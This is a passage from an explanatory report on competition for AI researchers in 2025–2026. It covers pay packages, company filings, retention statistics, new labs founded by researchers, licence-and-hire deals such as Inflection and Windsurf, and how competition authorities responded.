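The same contract can also sound larger than it is, because the package pays $186 million if the share price doubles. One person could truthfully describe it as $84 million of new money and another as an offer worth up to $186 million, which is one reason figures for the same offer can differ so much.

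Terms vary by company. Lutz reports that Meta's share grants in 2025 often vested immediately. If the $60 million of new shares in the example did so, the researcher could leave after 11 months with almost $67 million. Owners of shares in a private company may have to wait years for a chance to sell them.

### What official filings show

Company accounts are the best evidence on pay, though they give totals rather than individual packages. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, up from 55 the year before. Its staff costs were £258 million, or about £2.3 million per person, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). Share-based pay made up £167.8 million of that total, and wages and salaries £87.4 million.

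Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* explains that the share figure is the value the company booked as a cost, not money that employees received that year, and that employees can in practice sell their OpenAI shares only at special sales to investors. Two-thirds of the average package was wealth they could not freely spend. The other third, wages, averaged about £790,000, nearly 20 times the pay of a typical full-time worker in Britain.

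An average can also hide large differences. If ten of the 110 employees had received £10 million each, the other 100 would have averaged about £1.6 million.

Anthropic's British accounts gave a much lower figure, almost £560,000 per employee, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. The accounts date from an earlier stage, when Anthropic's London office was small and investors valued the whole company at no more than $183 billion, so they are a poor guide to which company paid more in 2025.

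US visa filings provide evidence on salaries, because employers that sponsor skilled foreign workers must tell the Department of Labor what they will pay them. The department publishes the data, which cover wages but not shares and so omit most of a senior researcher's package. Lutz lists base salaries at Meta of up to $440,000 for research engineers and $480,000 for software engineers, before bonuses and shares that can double or triple the total.

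Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. In it, the company said competition for qualified employees was exceptionally intense and had escalated significantly, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The same article put base salaries for senior software engineering roles at $350,000 to $850,000. Anthropic listed failure to keep key staff among the risks to investors, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. A stock market listing can increase that risk, because employees who sell enough shares may no longer need the job.

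Base salaries at these companies overlap a good deal, so most of the difference in pay between a well-paid engineer and a researcher with a nine-figure package must come from shares and bonuses. Public filings contain little information about the shares and bonuses individuals receive.

### Averages from investor documents

Mint's *OpenAI is paying employees more than any major tech startup in history* reports that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, citing financial data the company showed to investors. According to The Decoder, this was about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003.

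Share-based pay was 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, according to the same investor data. In the year before each company went public, the figure was 32.6% at the data company Palantir, 14.6% at Google and 5.9% at Facebook. The OpenAI figures are at least consistent with one another, since paying about 4,000 employees $1.5 million each would cost $6 billion, or 46% of the $13 billion in revenue the Financial Times reported for the year.

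In London, share-based pay averaged about £1.5 million, or roughly $2 million, per employee. This may be higher than the worldwide average because the London office does research for the parent company, while the worldwide figure also covers people in sales, law and administration. OpenAI's most sought-after researchers probably receive several times as much as either average.

### The headline offers of 2025

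The most famous figure came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor of Meta. In June 2025 he said on the podcast Uncapped that Meta was offering many of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of about $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Lutz notes that other reports agreed Meta was offering a great deal of money but disputed that it came as signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, whom Meta hired from OpenAI that month, publicly denied receiving such a bonus. Altman had heard from his staff about the offers, but he also had a reason to portray those who left as motivated by money.

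Lutz also relayed reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year for some people. The article, published by Fortune, mainly summarizes other outlets' reporting, so it adds little evidence for the $300 million figure. Fortune disclosed that it used generative AI for the first draft and that an editor checked the facts. The article also cites Bloomberg's report that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, received a package of more than $200 million over several years for moving to Meta.

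Meta's offer to Matt Deitke is one of the better documented, because reports name him and describe the negotiation. Deitke, who was 24, had left a doctoral programme, worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and co-founded the start-up Vercept. Meta first offered him about $125 million. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that he declined, met Zuckerberg and then accepted a revised offer of about $250 million over four years. That averages $62.5 million a year. By the earlier formula, a lab with $10 billion of compute would break even if he made it about 0.6% more productive than the next-best hire would.

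The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had worked at Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Zuckerberg had offered him a package that could reach $1.5 billion over at least six years, and that Tulloch had turned it down. Meta disputed the description. The figure depended on top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price, so it is more like the $186 million in the worked example than the $100 million. Spread over six years, it would have come to $250 million a year, which would require a 2.5% productivity gain at the same $10 billion lab.

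Tulloch joined Meta anyway that October. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* mentions a rumour that Meta recruited him after his start-up rejected a takeover bid. He worked in TBD Lab, the group at the centre of Meta's AI strategy. About 11 months later, in September 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported his departure. According to a person briefed on the matter, he had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new model family and assistant. Albergotti found no clear reason for his exit.

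We don't know what Tulloch accepted or how it vested. Under the hypothetical package above, someone who left after 11 months would have received about 7% of the headline amount. If Tulloch's pay vested immediately, he could have kept most of it. His case is therefore little evidence of whether Meta overpaid, but it shows that a researcher can leave within a year even after an enormous offer.

Smaller companies have begun to make large offers too. Renbarger and Weber heard from well-placed sources that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, was offering eight-figure packages and had given one intern $20 million. They wonder whether such sums reflect the importance of a few people or only the valuations of a bubble. Both could be true, since a company can pay important people in overvalued shares, and they then bear part of the risk that the price will fall.

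### How rivals responded

Meta's offers led OpenAI's leaders to rethink how much the company paid its staff, according to Lutz. One response was the retention grant, an extra award that employees collect only if they stay for an agreed period. The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was giving these grants to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, the largest worth millions of dollars. Retention grants cost less than matching every outside offer because the employer makes them before most employees have an outside offer, but they also go to many people who would have stayed anyway.

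In late 2025, OpenAI also relaxed its vesting rule, which had required new employees to work for at least six months before they were entitled to shares, according to Világgazdaság's *Az OpenAI bedobta a piros ászt az alkalmazottak kompenzációjánál* (2026). A shorter wait reduces the risk for someone leaving a secure job. It also reduces what employees lose if they leave soon after joining. In the worked example, removing the one-year cliff would let a researcher who left after 11 months keep an extra $11 million in new shares.

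OpenAI's shares are also harder to sell than Meta's, which trade every working day. OpenAI's staff depend on the company to arrange a sale. In October 2025 it let current and former employees sell about $6.6 billion of shares to investors, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. When OpenAI raised money in March 2026, investors valued it at $852 billion, so anyone who had sold $1 million of shares in October had missed a gain of about $700,000.

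A sale like this makes employees less likely to leave for a company with publicly traded shares, but it also gives them enough money to leave for other reasons. According to Dagens PS, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because its safety work had to make more progress first, so its staff may need more of these sales to turn their shares into cash.

### Computing power

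Even a nine-figure pay package wouldn't fund much frontier research. Renting a cluster of 10,000 chips at an assumed $2 per chip per hour costs $480,000 a day, so $100 million would last about seven months. Researchers who want to test ideas at the largest scale therefore have to work for an organisation that owns or rents a cluster, and persuade its managers to allocate them part of it.

Researchers have difficulty securing computing power in advance. A company can write a number of shares into a contract, but managers usually keep the right to move chips between projects. A researcher can therefore receive everything the contract promised and still lose the computing power needed for the work.

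Noam Shazeer's second departure from Google suggests how much computing power can matter to senior researchers. Google had brought him back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal with his start-up, Character.AI, and made him a co-leader of Gemini. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, Mint reports. Shortly afterwards, in June 2026, he left for OpenAI.

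OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that Shazeer would lead research on model architecture, the design of the network. That job takes a lot of computing power, because new designs have to be tested in large models as well as small ones. Former employees have said that Google's researchers must navigate internal politics to get computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

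But Shazeer has not publicly blamed the cut. In the announcement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*, he called leaving "a difficult decision" and praised his colleagues at Google. Altman had long wanted to hire him, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The order of events makes compute a plausible reason for the move, perhaps the most plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out these other reasons.

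Google's problem was probably how it divided its chips, not a shortage of them. Search, cloud customers and several research groups all compete for chips, so a senior researcher can lose out even at one of the richest companies in the world. A lab with less computing power overall may therefore be able to promise a particular researcher more.

### Purpose, colleagues and the value of Anthropic's shares

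Anthropic hired two of the best-known people to move in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined on 19 May after several years working independently. John Jumper announced on 19 June that he was leaving Google after nine years. 凤凰网 reports that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold 3, a version of the protein-structure program Jumper is known for, soon joined Anthropic too. Their moves fit the idea that good researchers attract others, but the two may equally have left Google for the same reasons as Jumper.

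Anthropic attributes its success in hiring to its mission of guiding the world safely through the development of AI. Nick Lewis, a recruiter at the company, said in an interview for SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) that Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview and turns away excellent candidates who don't share its values. SignalFire reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted. But Lewis was promoting his employer, and he recruited mainly for sales and other commercial jobs. A high acceptance rate is also easier to achieve if a company first screens out less keen candidates.

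The statistics on where AI staff prefer to work come mainly from a report that SignalFire (2025) published on 20 May. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These recruits had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

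Assuming people left at a steady rate, about 11% of Anthropic's recruits left each year, compared with 12% at DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. In its 2026 report, SignalFire put attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. The comparison is rough because that group includes long-serving engineers, who are less likely to leave, but it suggests that Anthropic's retention is good rather than extraordinary.

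SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted these ratios for the size of the companies. If it only counted moves, and OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, an engineer at OpenAI would have been only twice as likely to switch as one at Anthropic. SignalFire says some of the imbalance is to be expected between a fashionable start-up and a larger, older organisation.

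SignalFire's data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. The retention figures cover employees in general, not just researchers, and the figure for Meta covers the entire company because its AI division had no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new. The 2025 report predates Meta's hiring campaign that summer, and the 2026 edition has no new figures on retention or moves between labs. The results are reasonable evidence that Anthropic attracted and kept staff in its early years, but they can't explain why Karpathy and Jumper joined in 2026.

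Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that Amodei was worried about recruits who were attracted more by money than by Anthropic's purpose. According to Eastern Eye, the report relied on one person familiar with internal discussions, and Anthropic has not publicly commented. Mills (2026) then reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic was asking candidates a blunt question about money in interviews. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had answered honestly that they wouldn't be happy.

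A question like this may discourage some people from applying, but a determined candidate can rehearse the right answer. 凤凰网 repeats an internet user's unverified story about an applicant who deleted every post supporting open-source AI, practised arguing that open source was a security risk, and got a job paying $1 million a year.

The rising value of Anthropic's shares is the rival explanation for its popularity. An employee who received $100,000 of shares in 2023 would have had about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before accounting for dilution and restrictions on selling, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). Even people who joined in late 2025 had seen the value of their shares increase fivefold. Anthropic did not need to match Meta's offers if its shares could make a researcher almost as rich.

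Rising share prices also help explain why people stay. If the employee's $100,000 of shares vested evenly over four years, the quarter still unvested in August 2026 would be worth nearly $6 million. A rival would have to offer that much just to replace what the employee would forfeit by leaving. A high retention rate may therefore reflect vesting schedules as well as loyalty.

Past gains are a weaker explanation for the hires of 2026, because new employees don't share in them. Shares granted in the summer of 2026, at a valuation of about $1 trillion, would have gained 50% to 100% at the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that Anthropic sought in its November listing. That is an excellent return for a few months, but far smaller than the earlier 230-fold gain, and a famous researcher could probably have negotiated a similar sum from Meta. Anthropic's strong models and growing supply of compute could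 have attracted the same people.

Money and purpose are also hard to separate at Anthropic, because its shares became so valuable while it pursued its stated mission that employees who wanted both didn't have to choose. SignalFire's figures help a little, because they show that Anthropic was keeping its staff before most of the rise in its value, although its shares were already rising quickly. The listing should provide better evidence, because restrictions on selling shares end in stages, and employees who came mainly for the money will then be able to sell and leave.

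## Researchers who leave to found labs, and the deals that bring them back

A senior researcher with offers from several labs can also turn them all down and found a new one. Most technology founders have to build something investors can judge before they can raise much money, but AI investors now put a billion dollars or more into companies with nothing to sell because of what the founders built for earlier employers. Large companies then try to hire these researchers back, individually or through deals that move much of a team at once.

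### Funding before a product

Verdict attributes Thinking Machines Lab's success with investors to its founding team. The start-up raised $2 billion in July 2025, three months before it launched a product. Its chief executive, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her.

Investors in China also pay for a founder's record. 凤凰网's *年薪千万不如估值百亿* (2026) cites Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models and resigned in March 2026. Investors soon valued his next company at $2 billion, although it had no revenue, product or public name. Another founder raised money at a valuation of $200 million even though ByteDance, where he had been an intern, had dismissed him, accused him of sabotaging its training runs and demanded 8 million yuan in damages.

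Founding a lab can be attractive even to someone with a very large job offer. Suppose a lab offers a researcher $25 million a year for four years, or $100 million in total. The researcher could instead found a company and keep 10% of it, which would be worth $1 billion if the company sold for $10 billion. If the shares would otherwise be worth nothing, a 10% chance of that sale is worth $100 million on average, the same as the job. But a founder whose company is failing can usually go back to a lab. If the founder goes back after a year and still earns $25 million a year, failure costs only one year's pay, and about a 3% chance of the sale is enough to justify the attempt.

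Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) lists four reasons why AI founders give up sooner than earlier technology founders did. Many AI founders are researchers at heart. The labs build such similar products that joining a rival hardly feels like changing sides. Starting a company is now easy enough that founders have done it without much hardship. They can also often sell some of their shares to other investors early.

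Some founders mainly want to do research that their employer wouldn't support. Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to work on world models, which simulate the physical world. According to Verdict, he couldn't pursue them adequately at a company focused on language models. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean told The New York Times his new company might make decisions against its own financial interests, which would be harder at a public company like Google.

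### Five new labs compared

The table covers five labs that well-known researchers have founded since 2024.

| Lab | Founder and date | Money raised | Valuation | Staff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and two others, June 2024 | About $3 billion by April 2025; Nvidia planned to add $5 billion in July 2026 | $32 billion (April 2025) | About 50 (July 2025) | No model by January 2026 |
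| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati and five others, February 2025 | $2 billion; close to raising $5 billion more in November 2026 | $12 billion (July 2025); $40 billion in the new round | Between 100 and 150 or so (2026) | Tinker, a tool for adapting models; the Inkling models |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs | Yann LeCun and others, December 2025 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion (March 2026) | Unclear | Research on world models |
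| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, November 2025 | $1.1 billion | $5 billion (April 2026) | Seven cofounders; total unclear | Research on reinforcement learning |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three others, August 2026 | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed | 43 (December 2026) | Early results, shared with a few companies |

The labs' output explains little of the difference in their valuations, since Safe Superintelligence became far more valuable than AMI Labs or Ineffable without releasing anything. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Sutskever had earlier said Safe Superintelligence might not release a product until it had made a breakthrough in making powerful AI safer and easier to control. AMI Labs doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years. Investors in these labs have to rely on the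 founders' reputations for much longer than investors in an ordinary software company would.

Ineffable is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Silver used this method at DeepMind on AlphaStar, a program that could beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. Kahn reports that three of the six cofounders who joined him in 2026 had also worked on AlphaStar. The company's $1.1 billion seed round, its first large sale of shares to investors, was the biggest in European history, breaking a record AMI Labs had set a month earlier.

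Discovery Loop is the newest of the five. Google had tried to persuade Dean's group to stay, according to 凤凰网. In August 2026, Axios reported that Google would invest in the company and provide its cloud computing, which would at least give Google a share in whatever the group builds. On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion from investors led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures (also reported that day in CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*).

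The company hasn't disclosed the valuation its investors agreed to. Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* cites a Business Insider report that the company first sought money at a valuation of about $10 billion and, a few weeks later, at $50 billion. Those were asking prices in negotiations that could still have failed, so they are better evidence of the founders' confidence than of what anyone paid.

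Dean writes that Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. The count alone is weak evidence of progress, because it may include loops that found nothing useful. Dean also claims that the staff are at least ten times as productive per person as staff he has seen elsewhere. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that the company has published no data to support this claim.

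Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion comes to about $28 million for each of its 43 employees. At the price assumed earlier, $2 per chip per hour, the full amount is enough to rent 10,000 chips for almost seven years or 100,000 chips for about eight months. A new lab can therefore use the money from its first round to run many experiments, but not to train at the largest scale for long.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips these labs use, has become one of their main investors. Its planned $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence came with an agreement to increase that lab's computing power about tenfold. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia would supply about half of a $5 billion to $6 billion round. A lab that takes Nvidia's money will probably spend much of it on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia can accept a higher valuation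 than an investor who profits only from the shares.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, the French lab Mistral and other companies. Her five co-founders were John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch. Schulman had also co-founded OpenAI and later worked briefly at Anthropic.

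The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the $2 billion round in July 2025, which Kahn and Goldman describe as the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. Most reports valued Murati's company at $12 billion. Axios reported a value of $8 billion before the investment, which would make it $10 billion afterwards. Murati kept a deciding vote on the board, so her investors had little power over how she ran the team they had paid for. They also couldn't make its members stay.

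Meta considered buying the lab in 2025, according to a Business Insider report that The American Bazaar summarises. It's less clear whether Meta made a formal offer. In October 2025 Tulloch left for Meta, which had reportedly offered him an enormous pay package.

Three more members of the founding team left for OpenAI in January 2026: Metz, Sam Schoenholz and Zoph, who was the chief technology officer. Kahn and Goldman report conflicting accounts of Zoph's departure. According to the technology publication Core Memory, Murati told her staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote to her staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI didn't share the concerns about him. Neither Zoph nor either company responded to Kahn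 and Goldman on the record.

A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The same person said a lack of clarity about products had frustrated some staff, though the company had since dealt with this. Kahn and Goldman suggest that limited access to chips may also have played a part. All these explanations are plausible, but the first two come from one unnamed person who didn't work at the company.

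This person also suggested that Simo wanted to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. The company was then discussing a $50 billion valuation, and investors dislike founders leaving.

By April 2026 Meta had hired five members of the founding team, including Joshua Gross, who had helped build Tinker, according to The Next Web (2026). Business Insider later put the number at seven. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival* reports that Business Insider also counted 13 departures among the 42 founding staff, including three of the six co-founders. That is 31% in a little over a year, while SignalFire's older figures imply that OpenAI lost about 18% of its recruits each year and Meta 20%.

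Some of this turnover was predictable. Realtid notes that several people left around when they passed the one-year vesting cliff, so staff can look more loyal than they are during a start-up's first year.

Weng left in July. She said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job, Axios reports. She rejoined OpenAI within days, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). Of the six co-founders, only Murati and Schulman remained.

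Metz left OpenAI in 2024 to join Murati and returned in January 2026. He stayed about seven months, then in August joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, where he reports to Alexandr Wang, according to Fried (2026) in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

Nobody has published the terms of Metz's contracts or explained why he left OpenAI. OpenAI had dropped its six-month wait before new employees' shares began to vest, so he may have kept some of his new shares. Under a contract with a one-year cliff, he would have forfeited all of them, and Meta would probably have had to replace them.

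Thinking Machines nonetheless produced a lot. Tinker, which it launched in October 2025, lets developers adapt existing models on the company's computers. In July 2026 the company released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, and published its weights. Reviewers considered it the strongest open-weight model from outside China, but weaker than the best Chinese ones. Thinking Machines had also relied on Chinese models to build Inkling, drawing on DeepSeek-V3 for its design and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for part of its training data.

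A second generation followed in November. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the company trained the new model on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks and that the model scored far higher than the original on an index of general capability. The company acknowledged that the model was wordy and sometimes misused software tools. A smaller version, Inkling 2 Mini, can run on a laptop.

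Investors still seemed confident in Thinking Machines Lab. In November it was close to raising $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion before the new money, according to Business Insider reporting in *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). That was less than the $50 billion under discussion a year earlier but more than three times the July 2025 valuation. The company and the lead investor, Accel, declined to comment.

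As at Anthropic, a higher valuation also gives the remaining staff more to lose by leaving. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called losing staff the company's greatest risk and said that a recent funding round had eased it because employees now held substantial share options, 凤凰网 reports.

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, six months after losing Zoph and Metz, so it did not need either of them to produce a good model. Its staff had also grown from just over 40 to more than 150 in a year, according to Realtid. But Inkling was not a frontier model, and its dependence on Chinese designs suggests that the team had not yet found better methods of its own. The company might have built a frontier model if the people who left had stayed.

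Other start-ups have lost founders. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in mid-2025, after the start-up had rejected a takeover by Meta. Three of the five founders of H Company, a French start-up that raised $220 million in 2024, left citing "operational differences", Verdict reports.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

When Meta recruited from Thinking Machines one person at a time, it had no need to pay the start-up's investors. In a licence-and-hire deal, the large company pays the start-up as well as the people it hires. Contracts differ, but the deals usually have four steps:

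1. The large company and the start-up sign a licence. It allows the large company to use the start-up's models, code or data. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others.
2. The founders and the employees whom the large company wants resign and sign contracts with it. The start-up may also agree not to sue over the hiring.
3. The start-up passes most of the licence fee on to its shareholders. Investors often have a contractual right to recover their money before anyone else is paid. Employees receive something if they own vested shares or if the board decides to include them.
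4. The start-up keeps its name, its product, its customers and some cash. It appoints a new chief executive and often changes its strategy, because many of the people who would have built its next model have gone.

Employees can receive less from such a deal than from a sale of the company at the same price. Suppose a start-up receives $1 billion and distributes all of it. Investors own 50% of the shares, the founders 30% and other employees 20%, half of it unvested. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer might replace unvested shares with its own, and the employees would receive $200 million in total if they stayed until those shares vested. If the start-up instead pays out only on vested shares, the employees receive about $111 million, while the investors' payout rises from $500 million to $556 million and the founders' from $300 million to $333 million.

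Employees of Windsurf, which makes an AI programming tool, went through two deals in one weekend. The company had about 250 staff and had agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion, but that deal fell through. On 11 July 2025 Google announced it was hiring the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Google took a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology but no shares in the company.

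Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion in total. TechCrunch later reported that about half went to Windsurf's investors and the other half to pay packages for the roughly 40 people who moved, including a large share for the two founders. Split evenly among those 40, the second half would have been about $30 million per person. More than 200 people stayed at Windsurf, which had just lost its leaders and its expected buyer. The company kept more than $100 million in cash, but many of its newest employees reportedly received nothing from the payout.

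Jeff Wang, Windsurf's head of business, became interim chief executive. Three days after Google's announcement, Cognition, which makes a rival programming agent, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and customers. It promised all remaining employees a share of the proceeds and credited them with the shares they had earned so far, even if they had worked there for less than a year. Within weeks Cognition laid off 30 of them and offered the rest nine months' pay to leave, The Information reported. The remaining staff did much better than they had under Google's deal alone, but only because there was a second buyer, which nobody had been obliged to find.

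### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

The three best-known earlier deals all took place in 2024. The payment figures in the table come from news reports because the companies did not publish full terms.

| Start-up and buyer | Date | Reported payment | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | About $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | A company selling AI services to businesses |
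| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | About $330 million | David Luan, other co-founders and a large part of the team | A small company building software agents |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 staff | The chatbot business, with about 100 staff |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 of 250 staff | A business that Cognition bought three days later |

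Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, which gave Suleyman an experienced team for the new consumer AI division he headed. Google already had thousands of AI researchers and wanted particular people, above all Shazeer, so it hired less than a quarter of Character.AI's staff and about a sixth of Windsurf's.

Inflection and Adept had both found it expensive to compete with larger labs. Inflection's investors had put in well over a billion dollars, but its chatbot, Pi, had a small though loyal audience. Adept said that continuing with its original plan to build both general models and products would have meant spending a lot of time on fundraising. A deal let the founders keep building large models while another company paid for the work.

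Investors did best at Character.AI. The payment reportedly valued the company at $2.5 billion, two and a half times its value in 2023, and employees also received money for their vested shares. Inflection's investors reportedly got back a little more than they had put in, and Adept's roughly broke even.

A licence-and-hire deal does not guarantee that the people hired will stay. Google kept the right to use Character.AI's technology, but Shazeer left again in less than two years. If he was the main reason for the deal, Google paid more than $1 billion for each year of his work, although the money also bought his colleagues' work, the licence and any lasting contribution he made to Gemini.

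### How competition authorities responded

Merger law normally applies when one company buys another, or its shares or assets. In a licence-and-hire deal, the large company can argue it has bought none of these. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, rejected this argument in its 4 September 2024 decision on Microsoft and Inflection.

UK merger control covers deals in which two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and part of a business's activities can count as an enterprise. The CMA concluded that Inflection's team, together with its know-how and the licence, was an enterprise, so it had the power to review the deal. It then considered whether the deal had a realistic prospect of substantially reducing competition. Pi had few UK users compared with ChatGPT and other chatbots, and Inflection's models put little competitive pressure on other developers,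 so the CMA cleared the deal without a longer investigation.

The decision establishes that hiring a team can count as a merger in the UK, but not that it always will. Microsoft had hired almost everyone who built Inflection's models. A deal for 40 of 250 employees might be harder to describe as taking over part of a business, even if those 40 were its most important people.

The European Commission agreed that the Inflection deal was in substance a merger, but Inflection's revenue was too small for an automatic review. Several EU countries had asked the Commission to examine the deal on their behalf. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The Commission then took no decision on the merits. In November Germany's competition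 authority also called the deal a merger, but found that Inflection had too little business in Germany for the authority to intervene.

In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets, but not before hiring people, and generally not before taking a non-exclusive licence. A company can therefore complete a licence-and-hire deal immediately, while a takeover of similar size would usually have to wait at least 30 days and could lead to an investigation of a year or more. The authorities can still investigate a licence-and-hire deal afterwards, but by then the team has moved and may have been working on the buyer's models for months.

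The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was looking into Microsoft's deal with Inflection. A month later, Reuters reported that the FTC had asked Amazon for details about Adept. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its agreement with Character.AI to avoid a formal merger review. The enquiry was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. Google said it had no ownership stake in Character.AI, which remained a separate company.

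In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg that the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review. At that point neither US authority had sued over any of the four deals in the table. None of the enquiries appears to have produced a public decision since, so their status in late 2026, including that of the Google case, is uncertain.

### Whether these deals do harm

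Supporters say that licence-and-hire deals reward people for taking a risk and then let them work where they can do the most good. Few start-ups can pay for the largest training runs, so a researcher at one may have excellent ideas but be unable to test them at full scale. Joining a large company gives the researcher the chips to do so and brings the company ideas it lacks. Investors who recover their money can also fund the next start-up. Because the licence is usually non-exclusive, the technology remains available to others.

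Critics reply that a large company can remove a future competitor this way without anyone's permission. The start-up still exists legally, but it may no longer be able to train a competitive model. They also object to the treatment of employees. Many people accept a lower salary at a start-up because they expect to share in a successful sale. If the founders can sell the most valuable part of the company without selling the company itself, that expectation is worth less, and later start-ups will have to offer their staff more cash.

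Whether competition suffers depends on what the start-up would have become. The CMA thought Inflection was too weak for its loss to matter much. Inflection had few customers, but so did Anthropic in its early years, and the market changes every few months. Regulators who consider only current market share will miss most of the small labs that would later have become important, but assuming that every such lab might succeed would stop founders from leaving companies that really had failed.

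Banning licence-and-hire deals wouldn't keep researchers in start-ups. Meta hired at least five and perhaps seven of Thinking Machines' founding staff through individual offers, and paid the start-up no licence fee. A licence-and-hire deal is better for the employees left behind, because it brings money into the company. But hiring an entire team through separate offers is harder, and it gives the start-up time to raise pay or find new investors.

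Start-ups can address the unfairness to employees without waiting for a competition authority to act. Their share plans could treat a licence-and-hire deal as a sale, so that unvested shares vest early or receive part of the fee. Investors could ask founders to accept longer vesting periods. Axios recommended stricter retention terms for founders in October 2025, but found the following August that investors were instead letting founders sell shares earlier. An investor who insists on strict terms risks losing the deal to one who doesn't, so few are likely to insist while a famous researcher can raise a billion dollars in a few weeks.

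## Why companies create separate teams for AGI or superintelligence

A large company that hires a well-known researcher can place them in an existing research division or build a dedicated team around them. Companies usually explain such a team by its aim, but much of its effect comes from changes to deadlines, budgets and reporting lines, which would work the same way whatever the team was called.

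### Exploration and exploitation

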